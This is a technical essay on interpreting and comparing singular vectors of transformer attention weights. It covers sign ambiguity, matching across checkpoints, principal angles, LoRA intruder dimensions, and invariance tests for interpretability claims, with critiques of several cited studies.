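The word lists in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* include only the highest-scoring tokens under the sign that the software returned. Head 7 in layer 21 of Pythia-6.9B mattered mainly for questions about organizations, but its word lists concerned food, clothing and hobbies. The lowest-scoring tokens might have included words related to organizations, and would have been easy to check.

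*From Weights to Concepts* describes each singular vector of CLIP as a sum of concepts with non-negative weights, so a vector and its reverse get different descriptions. The method describes only the vector that the SVD returns. Describing the reverse takes a separate run, because the method first applies LayerNorm and subtracts an average image vector, and these steps add constants that don't change sign with the vector.

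The descriptions then determine which singular values to edit. To reduce the influence of backgrounds on bird classification, a language model rated the descriptions of 4,096 vectors, and the singular values of those that seemed related to backgrounds were set to zero. Accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, while deleting the same number of singular values at random lowered it to 45.1%. The edit doesn't depend on sign, since it removes the whole term, but the selection does, because each description covers only one end of a vector. A vector with backgrounds at the other end would have been kept, and a deleted vector may have had something useful at that end. Reversing all the signs and repeating the selection would show how much this matters.

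For vectors moderately related to unsafe content, the same work sets the singular value to −1 to try to push the representation away from that content. This reverses the term regardless of which signs the software returned. But if an input lies at the opposite end of the vector's direction, the original term already pushed away from the unsafe concept, so the edited term pushes towards it.

Some of the pairs it reports for CLIP look like opposites. For example, one term reads yellow and writes blue, and another reads white and writes black. These terms could reverse a two-ended colour direction, in which case $u_i^\top v_i$ should be strongly negative. They could also connect two separate colour features, which would allow a value near zero. A term that reads orange and writes purple fits reversal less well.

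Ahmad and colleagues found OV directions related to gender in a language model and showed that scaling and swapping them changed which pronoun the model predicted. These directions are a promising case for a two-ended reading. If "he" and "she" lie at opposite ends of one direction, multiplying its singular value by −1 should reverse the model's preference between them.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, label both $v$ and $-v$, treating them as separate features that are each active only when their dot product with the input is positive. They ran Llama 3.2-1B on five million tokens and had a language model describe each feature from the 16 examples that activated it most. They also tested how well each description predicted which texts would activate the feature.

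In head 25 of layer 11, the reverse of the first OV input direction responded to references to Christmas, and the reverse of the second responded to pumpkin spice and Halloween. The descriptions scored 0.93 and 0.96, compared with 0.143 for random predictions. An analyst who read the directions only as the SVD returned them would have missed both. Cho and colleagues caution that this kind of automatic labelling can also produce plausible descriptions of random directions, so the scores alone don't show that the model uses the reversed directions.

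They are less careful about sign when they draw a map of the heads. They represent each head by the stacked vector $[q_1;\,k_1;\,-q_1;\,-k_1]$, where $q_1$ and $k_1$ are the top singular vectors of its QK matrix, and include both signs of each vector because the vectors have no fixed orientation. But flipping the signs of $q_1$ and $k_1$ together negates the stacked vector, so a head's position on the map still depends on the sign the software returned. Their separate measure of the distance between heads avoids this problem by comparing the terms $\lambda_1q_1k_1^\top$, where $\lambda_1$ is the top singular value.

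## Comparing singular vectors between heads, checkpoints and models

Comparing whole terms $\sigma_iu_iv_i^\top$, as Cho and colleagues do in their distance measure, removes the sign ambiguity. The analyst still has to decide which terms to compare, how to handle groups of equal or nearly equal singular values, and whether the two matrices use the same coordinates.

### Matching vectors before comparing them

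The usual shortcut is to compare singular vectors that hold the same position when ordered by singular value, but this fails when close singular values swap positions. In the earlier fine-tuning example, $\mathrm{diag}(1.01,\,1.00)$ becomes $\mathrm{diag}(1.00,\,1.01)$. Each diagonal entry changes by only 0.01, yet the first singular vectors of the two matrices are perpendicular, as are the second, although each matrix's pair still spans the same plane.

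A better procedure starts with a table of the absolute cosines $|v_i^\top v_j'|$ for every pair and looks for the one-to-one matching with the largest total. Standard assignment routines, such as the Hungarian algorithm, find it without trying every permutation. Taking the largest remaining entry at each step can go wrong. With the cosines

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.5\\0.5&0.1\end{pmatrix},$$

this greedy rule takes 0.6 and is left with 0.1, while the crossed matching gets 0.5 twice.

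Absolute cosines on one side discard the relation between input and output. The product

$$(u_i^\top u_j')\,(v_i^\top v_j')$$

keeps it. This is the cosine between the two terms when each matrix is treated as one long vector, and it needs no absolute value, because a joint flip changes the sign of both factors. Between $\mathrm{diag}(2,\,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(2,\,-1)$, all the matched absolute cosines are 1, but the product for the second pair is −1: one matrix preserves the second coordinate and the other reverses it. An analyst can match terms by the size of the product and then read its sign.

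Matching also raises the cosine expected by chance. In 1,024 dimensions, the best absolute cosine among 64 unrelated candidates is typically about 0.08, compared with the 0.03 typical of a single unrelated pair. Matching can't help with vectors that have mixed. If two singular vectors with equal singular values are rotated by 45 degrees within their plane, all four absolute cosines are 0.71 and both matchings are equally good, so the analyst has to compare spans instead.

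### Principal angles and the choice of cutoff

Let the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be orthonormal bases of two subspaces. The principal angles $\theta_i$ between them are given by

$$\cos\theta_i=\sigma_i(Q_1^\top Q_2).$$

The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each further angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen in their subspaces. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of $Q_1^\top Q_2$, where the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces. Other orthonormal bases $Q_1R_1$ and $Q_2R_2$, with $R_1$ and $R_2$ orthogonal, give $R_1^\top Q_1^\top Q_2R_2$, which has the same singular values, so sign flips, swaps and rotations within a group don't change the angles. For the two nearly equal matrices above, both angles are zero.

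The sum of the squared cosines, $\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|^2$, measures the total overlap. Suppose that the subspaces have dimensions $k_1$ and $k_2$ in a space of width $d$, and that the second one is random. Averaged over all orientations, its projection $Q_2Q_2^\top$ is $(k_2/d)I$, because no direction is favoured and the trace must be $k_2$. The expected overlap is therefore

$$\mathbb E\,\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|^2=\frac{k_1k_2}{d}.$$

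Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 1,024-dimensional residual stream have an average overlap of 4 out of a possible 64, measured as the sum of the squared cosines of their principal angles. The angles typically range from a little over 60 degrees to nearly 90. A smallest angle of 60 degrees between two heads' subspaces would therefore not be evidence of a connection.

A fixed cutoff can create large angles by splitting a group of nearly equal singular values. If $\mathrm{diag}(3,\,1.01,\,1.00)$ changes to $\mathrm{diag}(3,\,1.00,\,1.01)$, the top direction and the span of all three stay the same, but the spans of the top two differ by angles of 0 and 90 degrees. Comparing the top 10 directions has the same problem whenever ranks 10 and 11 belong to one group, and the largest angles are the ones affected. The cutoff should fall at a gap in both spectra. Where there is no gap, the analyst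 can check how much of the span of one matrix's top 10 directions lies within the span of the other's top 20.

### Updates from different training methods

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev et al., 2026) uses principal angles to test whether different ways of training on mathematical reasoning change a model differently. Nikolich and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct with six training objectives, all using solutions from one set written by a stronger model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix and learns a low-rank update to add to it, here of rank 32. For each of 144 attention matrices, they compared the top 10 output directions of each objective's update with those from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates all the solutions.

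| Objective compared with SFT | Median smallest angle | Median largest angle |
|---|---|---|
| RFT: imitates only correct solutions | 6.7° | 36° |
| RIFT: weights solutions by reward | 8.2° | 40° |
| Offline GRPO: scores each solution against others for the same problem | 18.5° | 76° |
| DFT: multiplies each token's loss by the model's probability for it | 26.7° | 85° |
| DPO: learns to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones | 54.6° | 90° |

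The small angles are good evidence that SFT and RFT share their strongest output directions. The DPO figures show less separation than Nikolich and colleagues claim. They call its update "orthogonal at every singular index" because the largest angle was between 89.6 and 89.8 degrees in the middle half of the matrices. But two 10-dimensional subspaces that share nine directions and are orthogonal in the tenth also have a largest angle of 90 degrees. The smallest angle between SFT and DPO is 54.6 degrees. Random 10-dimensional subspaces would have a smallest angle of roughly 80 degrees or more, since the outputs of these matrices have at least 1,024 dimensions, so SFT and DPO overlap more than chance would predict.

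The cutoff may also inflate the larger angles. The SFT updates have an effective rank (an estimate of how many directions carry significant weight) of about 16, so the singular values just above and below the cutoff at rank 10 may well be close together. This could explain why the largest angle between SFT and RFT is 36 degrees even though their full updates have a cosine of 0.977. Checking the singular values around rank 10 would test this explanation.

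The objective alone also can't account for DPO's angles, because DPO trained at a learning rate ten times smaller and on about 1,800 pairs of solutions instead of about 75,000 single ones. When Nikolich and colleagues changed only the learning rate of SFT, by a factor of ten, the cosine between the two updates was about 0.55.

Their test with a second random seed shows how differently the two sides of an update can behave. At the lowest learning rate, the same objective gave updates with a cosine of only 0.07. The leading output directions still agreed, at 0.99, while the leading input directions had a cosine of 0.07. They attribute this to LoRA's random starting point, and a short calculation shows why. Write the update as $LA$, where $L$ starts at zero and $A$ starts at a random matrix $A_0$. After one step of gradient descent, the update is proportional to $GA_0^\top A_0$, where $G$ is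 the gradient for the full matrix. If one term dominates, so that $G\approx s\,pq^\top$, then

$$GA_0^\top A_0\approx s\,p\,(A_0^\top A_0q)^\top .$$

The output direction is $p$ for every seed. The input direction is $q$ mapped into the random subspace spanned by the 32 rows of $A_0$, and different seeds give nearly unrelated subspaces. The methods in the table all started from the same $A_0$, so the high agreement between their input directions (at least 0.94 for every pair without DPO) is only weak evidence that the objectives make a model respond to the same inputs. The two seeds' updates were also functionally similar, since averaging them changed the loss by only 0.004.

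Nikolich and colleagues point out that the product $LA$ doesn't depend on how LoRA splits it. However, the angles depend on the coordinates inside each head. The output directions of the query, key and value matrices lie in those coordinates, so a change of basis that stretches the coordinates alters the angles. All six methods started from one stored model, so the comparison between them is consistent, but an equivalent copy of that model could give different angles.

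### Intruder dimensions

Comparing a fine-tuned matrix with the original raises the question of whether training has added new directions or only adjusted old ones. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, call a singular vector $y_j$ of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its best match among all the singular vectors $x_i$ of the original is poor:

$$\max_i\,|x_i^\top y_j|<\epsilon .$$

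The search covers every $i$, so a swap of ranks can't produce an intruder. The absolute value is essential because without it, a vector that had only changed sign would have a best match of zero and count as an intruder. The paper's printed definition and algorithm leave out the absolute value, although a figure caption refers to absolute cosines.

In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA updates of rank up to 256 produced intruders among the top 10 singular vectors, and in the smaller RoBERTa-base, updates of rank up to 16 did so consistently. Full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, almost never produced them, even with $\epsilon$ between 0.6 and 0.9. The number of intruders also correlated with forgetting. In RoBERTa, where forgetting was measured as the rise in loss on pre-training text, the rank correlation was 0.971 across training runs and epochs. In LLaMA2-7B, where forgetting meant lower scores on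 unrelated tasks, the correlation was 0.59.

Shuttleworth and colleagues then took a LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics and shrank the strongest intruder in each weight matrix to 30% of its size. Forgetting fell by 33.3%, while test accuracy fell by 0.1%. In RoBERTa, forgetting increased when they instead shrank a neighbouring pre-trained direction.

Near-equal singular values can produce false intruders under this definition. Suppose fine-tuning only mixes $k$ old vectors within their span. The squared cosines between a new vector and those $k$ old ones add up to one, so the largest absolute cosine is at least $1/\sqrt k$. With $\epsilon=0.5$, a false intruder can appear only if $k$ is at least five, and even with $k=10$, a random rotation puts a given new vector below the threshold only about one time in ten. With $\epsilon=0.8$, $k=2$ is enough, because a 45-degree rotation makes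 both absolute cosines about 0.71.

Summing squared cosines over neighbouring ranks helps distinguish a new direction from a mixture of old singular vectors. If a supposed intruder's squared cosines with a few adjacent old vectors sum to nearly 1, those vectors have only mixed. For a new direction, the squared cosines are spread thinly over all the old vectors. Shuttleworth and colleagues model an intruder as the result of adding $\lambda vv^\top$ to the weights, with $v$ random and $\lambda$ above the largest singular value. In RoBERTa's 768 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine between such a $v$ and any old vector would typically be about 0.12.

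Mixing is unlikely to explain the top-ranked intruders. The example that Shuttleworth and colleagues plot has almost no similarity to any old vector. Mixing would need a group of hundreds of vectors with close singular values to produce this, and the leading singular values are usually the best separated. Intruders also grew stronger and rose in rank during training, which suggests a growing new term. The intervention also showed a functional difference that a change of basis within a group would not predict.

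Intruder counts are less reliable for singular vectors with smaller singular values, where the perturbation theory given earlier predicts strong mixing. When Shuttleworth and colleagues examined the whole spectrum at $\epsilon=0.5$, they found intruders in full fine-tuning too. On some tasks it had more than rank-one LoRA once they included the last 20% of the vectors, and for LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on code the two methods looked similar.

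### Comparing heads through their factors

Two heads in one model share a residual stream but not their internal coordinates. To find out whether they read the same things, an analyst might multiply their key matrices to get $W_KW_K'^\top$ and take its singular values. Each head allows its own change of basis, so the same two heads can also give

$$(CW_K)(C'W_K')^\top=C\,(W_KW_K'^\top)\,C'^\top .$$

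Suppose two heads read the first two coordinates of a stream of width three, and each has a key matrix whose rows are the first two axes. The product of one key matrix with the transpose of the other is the identity, so both singular values are 1. Multiplying one head's key matrix on the left by $C=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, and compensating in its query matrix, changes the singular values to 1.618 and 0.618, although neither head's behaviour changes. These values can't both be cosines of angles between the row spaces, because a cosine can't exceed 1. Replacing each key matrix with an orthonormal basis of its row space before taking the product gives two angles of zero, with or without $C$.

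Yao and colleagues criticize two published comparisons on these grounds. *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation* (Fokoué, 2026) treats the heads of a layer as an ensemble of statistical estimators whose joint error depends on how different they are. It equates the cosines of the principal angles with the singular values of $W_KW_K'^\top/d_{\text{head}}$, without orthonormalizing. It defines a Head Diversity Index as one minus the sum of the squares of these singular values, averaged over pairs of heads.

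The index should be 0 for identical heads and 1 for perpendicular ones. For identical heads of dimension 64 whose key matrices have orthonormal rows, every singular value is $1/64$, their squares sum to $1/64$, and the index is 0.984, which would mean almost perfect diversity. Multiplying all the keys by 10 and dividing the queries by 10 leaves the heads unchanged but moves the index to about −155. Only the value 1 is reliable. It occurs when the product is zero, and a zero product stays zero under any $C$ and $C'$, so the index still identifies perpendicular subspaces correctly.

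The other case is *PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method that increases a model's attention to highlighted parts of a prompt. For each head, they record key vectors when the model is given a text alone, with a relevant question and with an irrelevant one, and compute the SVD of a matrix built from the differences. The cosines between different heads' leading directions were close to those between random vectors, and Ge and colleagues conclude that the method finds directions specific to each head. A matrix that leaves out the irrelevant question gave cosines of up to 0.76 in early layers.

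These vectors lie in the heads' internal coordinates, so two heads with the same function can have a cosine near zero if their coordinates differ. Yao and colleagues add that the random baseline has the same flaw, because stretching the coordinates makes uniformly distributed directions non-uniform. Rotary encoding limits which coordinate changes preserve a head's function, but some still do. For example, rotating one coordinate pair by 180 degrees in both a head's queries and keys preserves its attention scores but reverses the sign of that pair's contribution to the cosine with every other head. The steering method applies each head's directions only within that head, so its results don't depend on this comparison. It matched or beat the best existing method in 19 of 20 cases across four benchmarks and five models.

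### Comparing heads through products and spans

*Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) avoids internal coordinates by comparing whole QK matrices. It measures the similarity of $M$ and $M'$ with the inner product

$$\mathrm{tr}(M^\top M')=\sum_{i,j}\sigma_i\sigma_j'\,(u_i^\top u_j')(v_i^\top v_j').$$

The right side sums the sign-invariant products used above for matching, weighted by the singular values, so it needs no matching and is unaffected by tied singular values. The paper motivates this by noting that queries and keys can be rotated together, but the result holds for any invertible change of basis, since the QK matrix doesn't change. A few directions with large singular values can dominate the sum.

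The projection kernel gives every direction equal weight. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* defines it as the sum of squared cosines of the principal angles between two heads' subspaces of the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{PK}=\sum_i\cos^2\theta_i=\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|^2 .$$

An analyst can see how strongly one head feeds another's queries by comparing the column space of the earlier head's $W_O$ with the row space of the later head's $W_Q$. Each space is computed from a single factor, but both stay the same under a change of basis within either head. Yao and colleagues approve the method for this reason. The order of the singular vectors also doesn't matter, because the method uses the whole 64-dimensional span.

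The paper tests the projection kernel on GPT-2 small, where earlier work had linked 36 of the 144 heads to one task, completing a sentence with the right person's name. It ranks pairs of heads by similarity and checks whether those 36 heads appear near the top. The average area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.395 for the projection kernel and 0.265 for the composition score. The kernel also did better on average in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190). But for connections into value matrices in GPT-2 small, it reached 0.289, while a similarity based on aligning the weight matrices reached 0.428. All of these tests use annotations for a single task, and a measure that misses those heads may still find other real connections.

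Equal weighting makes a direction that a head barely uses count as much as its strongest one. For random subspaces in GPT-2 small, the expected kernel is $64^2/768\approx5.33$, and the paper's approximation gives a standard deviation of only 0.11. But even the type of pairing closest to this baseline had a visibly different spread, so a kernel many standard deviations above 5.33 doesn't by itself establish a special link between two heads. Comparing a pair with other pairs of the same type is safer.

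The composition score has a different weakness from Fokoué's index. Changes of basis within heads don't affect the score, because it uses the QK and OV products. But the paper shows that the score changes if one inserts an invertible matrix and its inverse between the writing head and the reading head, which amounts to changing the residual stream's coordinates. Such a change can also affect the projection kernel, because stretching the stream changes angles between subspaces. The kernel's advantage over the score is empirical, since folding and centring barely changed it, as reported above.

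### Comparing independently trained models

Checkpoints from one training run share a residual stream, and so do a model and its fine-tuned versions. Two models trained from different seeds do not. Let $R$ be a rotation of the residual stream, after folding in the learned scales. With LayerNorm, $R$ also has to leave the all-ones direction fixed. Every matrix that reads from the stream absorbs $R^\top$ and every matrix that writes to it absorbs $R$, so an OV matrix becomes

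$$RMR^\top=\sum_i\sigma_i\,(Ru_i)(Rv_i)^\top .$$

Rotating a model's coordinates without changing its function preserves the singular values but rotates every singular vector. For example, a quarter turn changes $\mathrm{diag}(2,\,1)$ into $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,2)$, whose leading input direction is perpendicular to the old one. Comparing singular vectors between a model and a randomly rotated copy of itself would therefore give cosines no better than chance. Comparing subspaces through orthonormal bases doesn't help, because the subspaces have rotated too.

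Directions from separate models therefore need an alignment map first, a requirement that Yao and colleagues extend to any comparison between different representation spaces. A simple map uses activations. The analyst runs both models on the same text, splits it into the same tokens, and stores the residual vectors from a chosen layer as the columns of $X$ and $Y$. The rotation or reflection that brings $RX$ closest to $Y$ in squared error comes from another SVD:

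$$YX^\top=P\Sigma N^\top,\qquad R=PN^\top .$$

The analyst can then match $Ru_i$ and $Rv_i$ with the other model's singular vectors as before. The order of the heads is also arbitrary, so the analyst has to match the heads first.

The map $R$ is also ambiguous, because the text hardly determines it along directions where the activations barely vary together and the singular values of $YX^\top$ are close to zero. A rotation in 1,024 dimensions has 523,776 free angles, so fitting it takes many more tokens than the stream has dimensions, and the analyst should check the fit on held-out documents. Two separately trained models need not be related by a rotation. If $RX$ stays far from $Y$ on new text, a low cosine between singular vectors may reflect a poor map, so it is weak evidence that the heads differ. A high cosine also needs a control, because the fit tends to align the directions of greatest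 variance. The analyst can measure how much agreement variance alone creates by aligning only the two models' principal components, without matching activations by token.

Some comparisons between models don't require a map between their residual streams. Rotating the stream preserves each dot product $u_i^\top v_i$ and every principal angle between two heads of the same model, so an analyst can compare the pattern of projection kernels in one model with the pattern in another. Rotation also preserves token scores, because the unembedding $W_U$ becomes $W_UR^\top$ and $W_UR^\top Ru_i=W_Uu_i$. If two models have the same vocabulary, the correlation between the token scores of $u_i$ and $u_j'$ measures how similar the two directions are. This works best in later layers, where the output directions have readable word lists.

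## Testing whether an interpretation survives

Token scores let us compare two models because they stay the same when the residual stream rotates. Similarly, any claim about a model based on its weights must hold for every equivalent description of the model. For singular vectors, equivalent descriptions can differ in how the product is split into factors, in the basis chosen for vectors with equal singular values, and in the shared sign of each pair of left and right vectors.

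### One claim, many descriptions

Yao and colleagues state the test in general form. They break a claim into four parts: a group $G$ of changes that count as only redescribing the representation, a kind of object (such as a direction or a subspace), a procedure that computes the object from the representation, and a statement about the object. For every change in $G$, the procedure must find the same object in the new coordinates, and the statement must keep its truth value. Taking the span of the rows of $W_V$ meets the first condition, but taking the top input direction of $W_V$ does not, because the example in the section on factors moved that direction 58 degrees away from the product's top input direction without changing the head.

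$G$ has to include every change to the weights that the architecture allows without altering the model's outputs. If a quantity differs between two sets of weights that compute the same function, it is a property of the weights and not of the function.

A vague enough claim always survives, such as "This head reads from at most 64 dimensions", which holds for every head in GPT-2. Yao and colleagues therefore measure a claim's strength by the largest group of changes under which it survives. Any invertible linear change of coordinates preserves spans, rotations and uniform rescaling preserve angles, and only rotations preserve lengths. Singular vectors depend on angles and relative lengths, so claims about them depend on the inner product the analyst chose when preparing the matrix.

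The test also applies to methods that use a model's internal geometry. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding some of the keys stored for earlier tokens. It chooses which keys to discard by the cosine similarity between keys within a head. A change of key coordinates can alter these cosines without altering any attention score, just as a change of coordinates altered the angles between value vectors earlier, so KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two equivalent models. Yao and colleagues object to explaining the head's computation by angles that the computation doesn't determine, though they don't dispute that KeyDiff works well on the models people tested.

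This algebraic test does not account for nearly equal singular values, so a claim about an individual singular vector must also hold under the small perturbations described earlier, such as moving to a neighbouring checkpoint.

One objection to the whole approach is that training returns one particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about the model people run. Yao and colleagues agree, but reply that the fact concerns those weights and the procedure that produced them. They argue that anyone who attributes the geometry to something more general has to show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs.

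Stored coordinates still have a legitimate use under this reply, since an engineer compressing a particular file may need to know about them. But even if a coordinate encoded the same feature in every run, that would be a regularity of the training recipe, not a property of the function the network computes.

### Which claims hold up

| Claim | Verdict | Reason | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spectrum is concentrated | Survives for a named preparation | Factors, basis and signs don't affect the product's singular values, but folding, centring and weighting do | Compare with products of random factors |
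| The head reads from this subspace | Survives if the cutoff falls at a gap | The span is the same in every basis | Measure principal angles between neighbouring checkpoints |
| This direction means X | Survives only if the singular value is well separated or a further rule picks the direction | Vectors with close singular values mix | Perturb the matrix, and rotate within the group |
| The head contains $k$ separate subfunctions | Doesn't follow from the SVD | The division into terms depends on the basis | Repeat the analysis in rotated bases, and ablate each piece |
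| The positive end means fire | Fails as stated | A joint flip moves fire to the negative end | Find which ends real inputs reach, and ablate one end |
| Coordinate 17 of the value vector encodes X | Fails | A change of head coordinates replaces coordinate 17 | Measure again after random changes of coordinates, and compare seeds for claims about training |

Some of the claims that fail can be reworded so that they survive. "Inputs about fire lie at the end that raises the scores of fire words" survives a joint flip because the input and output labels switch ends together. An analyst can replace the claim about coordinate 17 with the claim that some linear combination of the value vector's coordinates predicts whether a text mentions a date. If the weights $w$ make this prediction from the value vector $W_Vx$, then $B^{-\top}w$ makes the same prediction from $BW_Vx$.

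The claim about separate subfunctions has a problem that no amount of stability can fix. Suppose that a head writes $(1,0)$ in response to the feature $a_1=(1,0)$ and writes $(0,1)$ in response to the feature $a_2=(0.6,\,0.8)$. Its matrix is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values 1.26 and 0.63. These are far apart, so both singular pairs are individually defined up to sign. But $v_1=(0.894,\,0.447)$ has the same cosine, 0.894, with both features, and $u_1=(0.707,\,0.707)$ is an equal mixture of the two outputs. The second pair contrasts the two functions. The SVD has to return perpendicular directions, and the head's features aren't perpendicular, so neither term is one of the functions. Passing the invariance test is necessary for an interpretation, but it isn't sufficient.

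### Matching the control to the question

A control helps only if it changes the thing that the claim is about and keeps the rest.

| Comparison | What it keeps | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian matrix | The size of the matrix | Training put readable structure somewhere in the matrix |
| Random subspaces of equal dimension | The number of directions | This subspace matters more than a typical one |
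| Randomly reoriented singular vectors | The singular values and the rank | The spectrum alone doesn't explain the result |
| Joint rotation within a group of close singular values | Both spans, and the matrix almost exactly | The individual singular directions are special |

Millidge and Black used Gaussian matrices as their control and found readable word lists only in the trained weights. If every direction in a head's output space related to publishing, any orthonormal basis of that space would produce readable lists and so beat the Gaussian control. The comparison therefore shows that training put meaning into the subspace, but the singular vectors could still be an arbitrary choice within it. Testing whether they are special requires rotating them within the subspace.

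For a group of $k$ close singular values, the analyst draws a random $k$ by $k$ orthogonal matrix $R$, replaces $U$ and $V$ by $UR$ and $VR$, and scores the new directions the same way as the originals. Many such draws show how the original directions rank among random rotations. If they score like typical rotations, the interpretation applies to the subspace they span rather than to the individual directions. If they score clearly higher, the small gaps between the singular values carry information about the features. When the singular values are exactly equal, the basis the program returns is arbitrary, so the weights give it no advantage over other rotations.

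### The case for alignment with features

Whether individual singular vectors correspond to features is the question that Franco and colleagues study. In their toy model, each token is a sum of feature vectors. Every feature occurs with a fixed probability and, when present, has a random strength between 0 and 1. The model learns the feature vectors and the attention head together, under two losses. One rewards recovering each token's feature strengths from its vector, and the other rewards matching a target attention pattern. The target score for a query token and a key token is

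$$\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,f_i^{\text{query}}f_j^{\text{key}},$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and the table $T$ sets how strongly each pair of features should attract attention.

The features and singular vectors both moved as they came into alignment. In a run with four feature pairs, the leading query direction settled around step 1,500, near a feature that had hardly moved. The next query direction kept shifting until about step 4,000, and its feature then moved abruptly. Franco and colleagues attribute that move to the recovery loss, which penalizes overlap between features and so pushes them to become perpendicular. They prove a simplified version with the head held fixed. If some arrangement is optimal for attention and also makes the second key feature perpendicular to the first, then the key features are perpendicular at the training optimum.

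Their main theorem, which gives $u_1\propto\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1$ for a head with a single pair of interest, implies that a singular vector is a detector and not a copy of the feature. Suppose that the query tokens contain only two features, $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(0.6,\,0.8)$. Then

$$\Sigma_X=\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_X^{-1}x_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.75\end{pmatrix},$$

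so $u_1=(0.8,\,-0.6)$. This vector is perpendicular to $x_2$, which lets the head ignore the second feature, but it lies 37 degrees from the feature that it detects. Multiplying $u_1$ by $\Sigma_X$ brings back the direction of $x_1$. An analyst who turns $u_1$ itself into words would be describing the detector.

The proof takes a reference head with the matrix

$$\Omega_T=\alpha\,(\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1)(\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1)^\top,$$

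where $y_1$ is the key feature, $\Sigma_Y$ is the key-side counterpart of $\Sigma_X$, and $\alpha$ is a positive number. A second head with the matrix $\Omega$ learns to imitate its attention. The loss is smallest when the two attention patterns agree on every input. Softmax gives equal patterns only if the two heads' scores differ by the same constant for every key. Subtracting the score of one key from another's removes the constant and leaves

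$$r^\top(\Omega-\Omega_T)(s_j-s_1)=0$$

for every query token $r$ and all key tokens $s_1$ and $s_j$. Random tokens vary in every direction, so this forces $\Omega=\Omega_T$.

Much of the result therefore follows from the choice of reference head. When there are more features than dimensions, a matrix generally can't give a score of one when both features are present and exactly zero otherwise, and $\Omega_T$ is the least-squares compromise. The theorem shows that training recovers this compromise from a head that already implements it, but not that training on the original target would produce it. The toy runs use the original kind of target, and their results agree with the formula.

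Real features are spread much less evenly than those in the basic toy model. Franco and colleagues write $\Sigma_X=\tfrac ND(I+E)$ for $N$ features in $D$ dimensions and measure the unevenness by the largest singular value of $E$. They prove a bound on the angle between a singular vector and a feature, but if both sides are equally uneven, the bound is informative only when this value is below about 0.11. They measured values from 10 to 55 in GPT-2 small, using sparse autoencoder directions as stand-ins for its features.

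To test a case that the theorem's proof doesn't cover, they ran a simulation that stretched the toy features by similar amounts and trained only the head. The mean cosine between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75, but even a random direction's best match would have a cosine of about 0.6, because the simulation had only 10 dimensions and 10 singular vectors. Multiplying the singular vectors by $\Sigma_X$ improved the match considerably, which supports the theorem's formula in this case.

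The choice of targets also favours alignment. In the run with 20 feature pairs, the target strengths fell from 26 to 7 in steps of one, and the robustness tests used strengths of 24, 21, 18 and 15. The singular values followed the targets, so they were never tied. Runs in the appendices varied how often features occur, the balance between the losses, the number of features, the head dimension, the number of keys and the random seed. Runs with rotary encoding also showed alignment, whether or not a feature's target depended on position. None of these runs gave two pairs equal strength or rotated the singular vectors within a group of close singular values.

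If two pairs of perpendicular features had the same strength $s$, an ideal head would contain $s\,(x_1y_1^\top+x_2y_2^\top)$. An SVD program could then return $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ paired with $(y_1+y_2)/\sqrt2$, and the measured alignment would drop even though the head had learned both pairs perfectly. The toy results therefore support reading individual vectors where the singular values are well separated. Rerunning the model with tied targets would take little compute and would show how often small random differences in training separate the features anyway.

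Alignment also weakens when a head has to attend to more feature pairs than it has dimensions. In a head with five dimensions and up to 10 pairs, the strongest pairs still had their own singular vectors, but the pairs with the weakest targets all shared the last one. The head could then respond to a query feature from one pair and a key feature from another. A single label for the weakest direction of such a head would be wrong, even if the direction was stable.

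### Sparse attention scores and the rotated basis

In a real model nobody knows the true features, so Franco and colleagues test a consequence of alignment. If a head attends because of one feature pair, and that pair lies along one pair of singular vectors, then one term of

$$x_{\text{query}}^\top\,\Omega\,x_{\text{key}}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,(u_i^\top x_{\text{query}})(v_i^\top x_{\text{key}})$$

should supply most of the score. The idea goes back to Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. For GPT-2 small, they set aside as noise the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less. Typically no more than 20 of the 64 terms remained, and often only two or three.

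Softmax responds only to differences between scores, so the later work replaces the score with relative attention, the score of the attended key minus the average score of the other keys. To measure sparsity, Franco and colleagues take the $n$ terms $c_i$ of this quantity and compute

$$S=\frac{\big(\frac1n\sum_i|c_i|\big)^2}{\frac1n\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

$S$ is 1 if all terms have the same size and $1/n$ if only one is nonzero. In the toy model, $S$ fell during training when a feature pair of interest was present and stayed much higher when there was no such pair.

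The main test on a real model used Pythia-160M, which has 130 available training checkpoints. In the prompt, Simon and Andrew are introduced, Simon decides to give away a basketball, and the model has to complete the text with "Andrew". Franco and colleagues tracked 12 heads that earlier work had linked to this task, each at one pair of tokens. Averaged over these heads, $S$ fell during training along much the same curve as in the toy model, although some heads never became very sparse.

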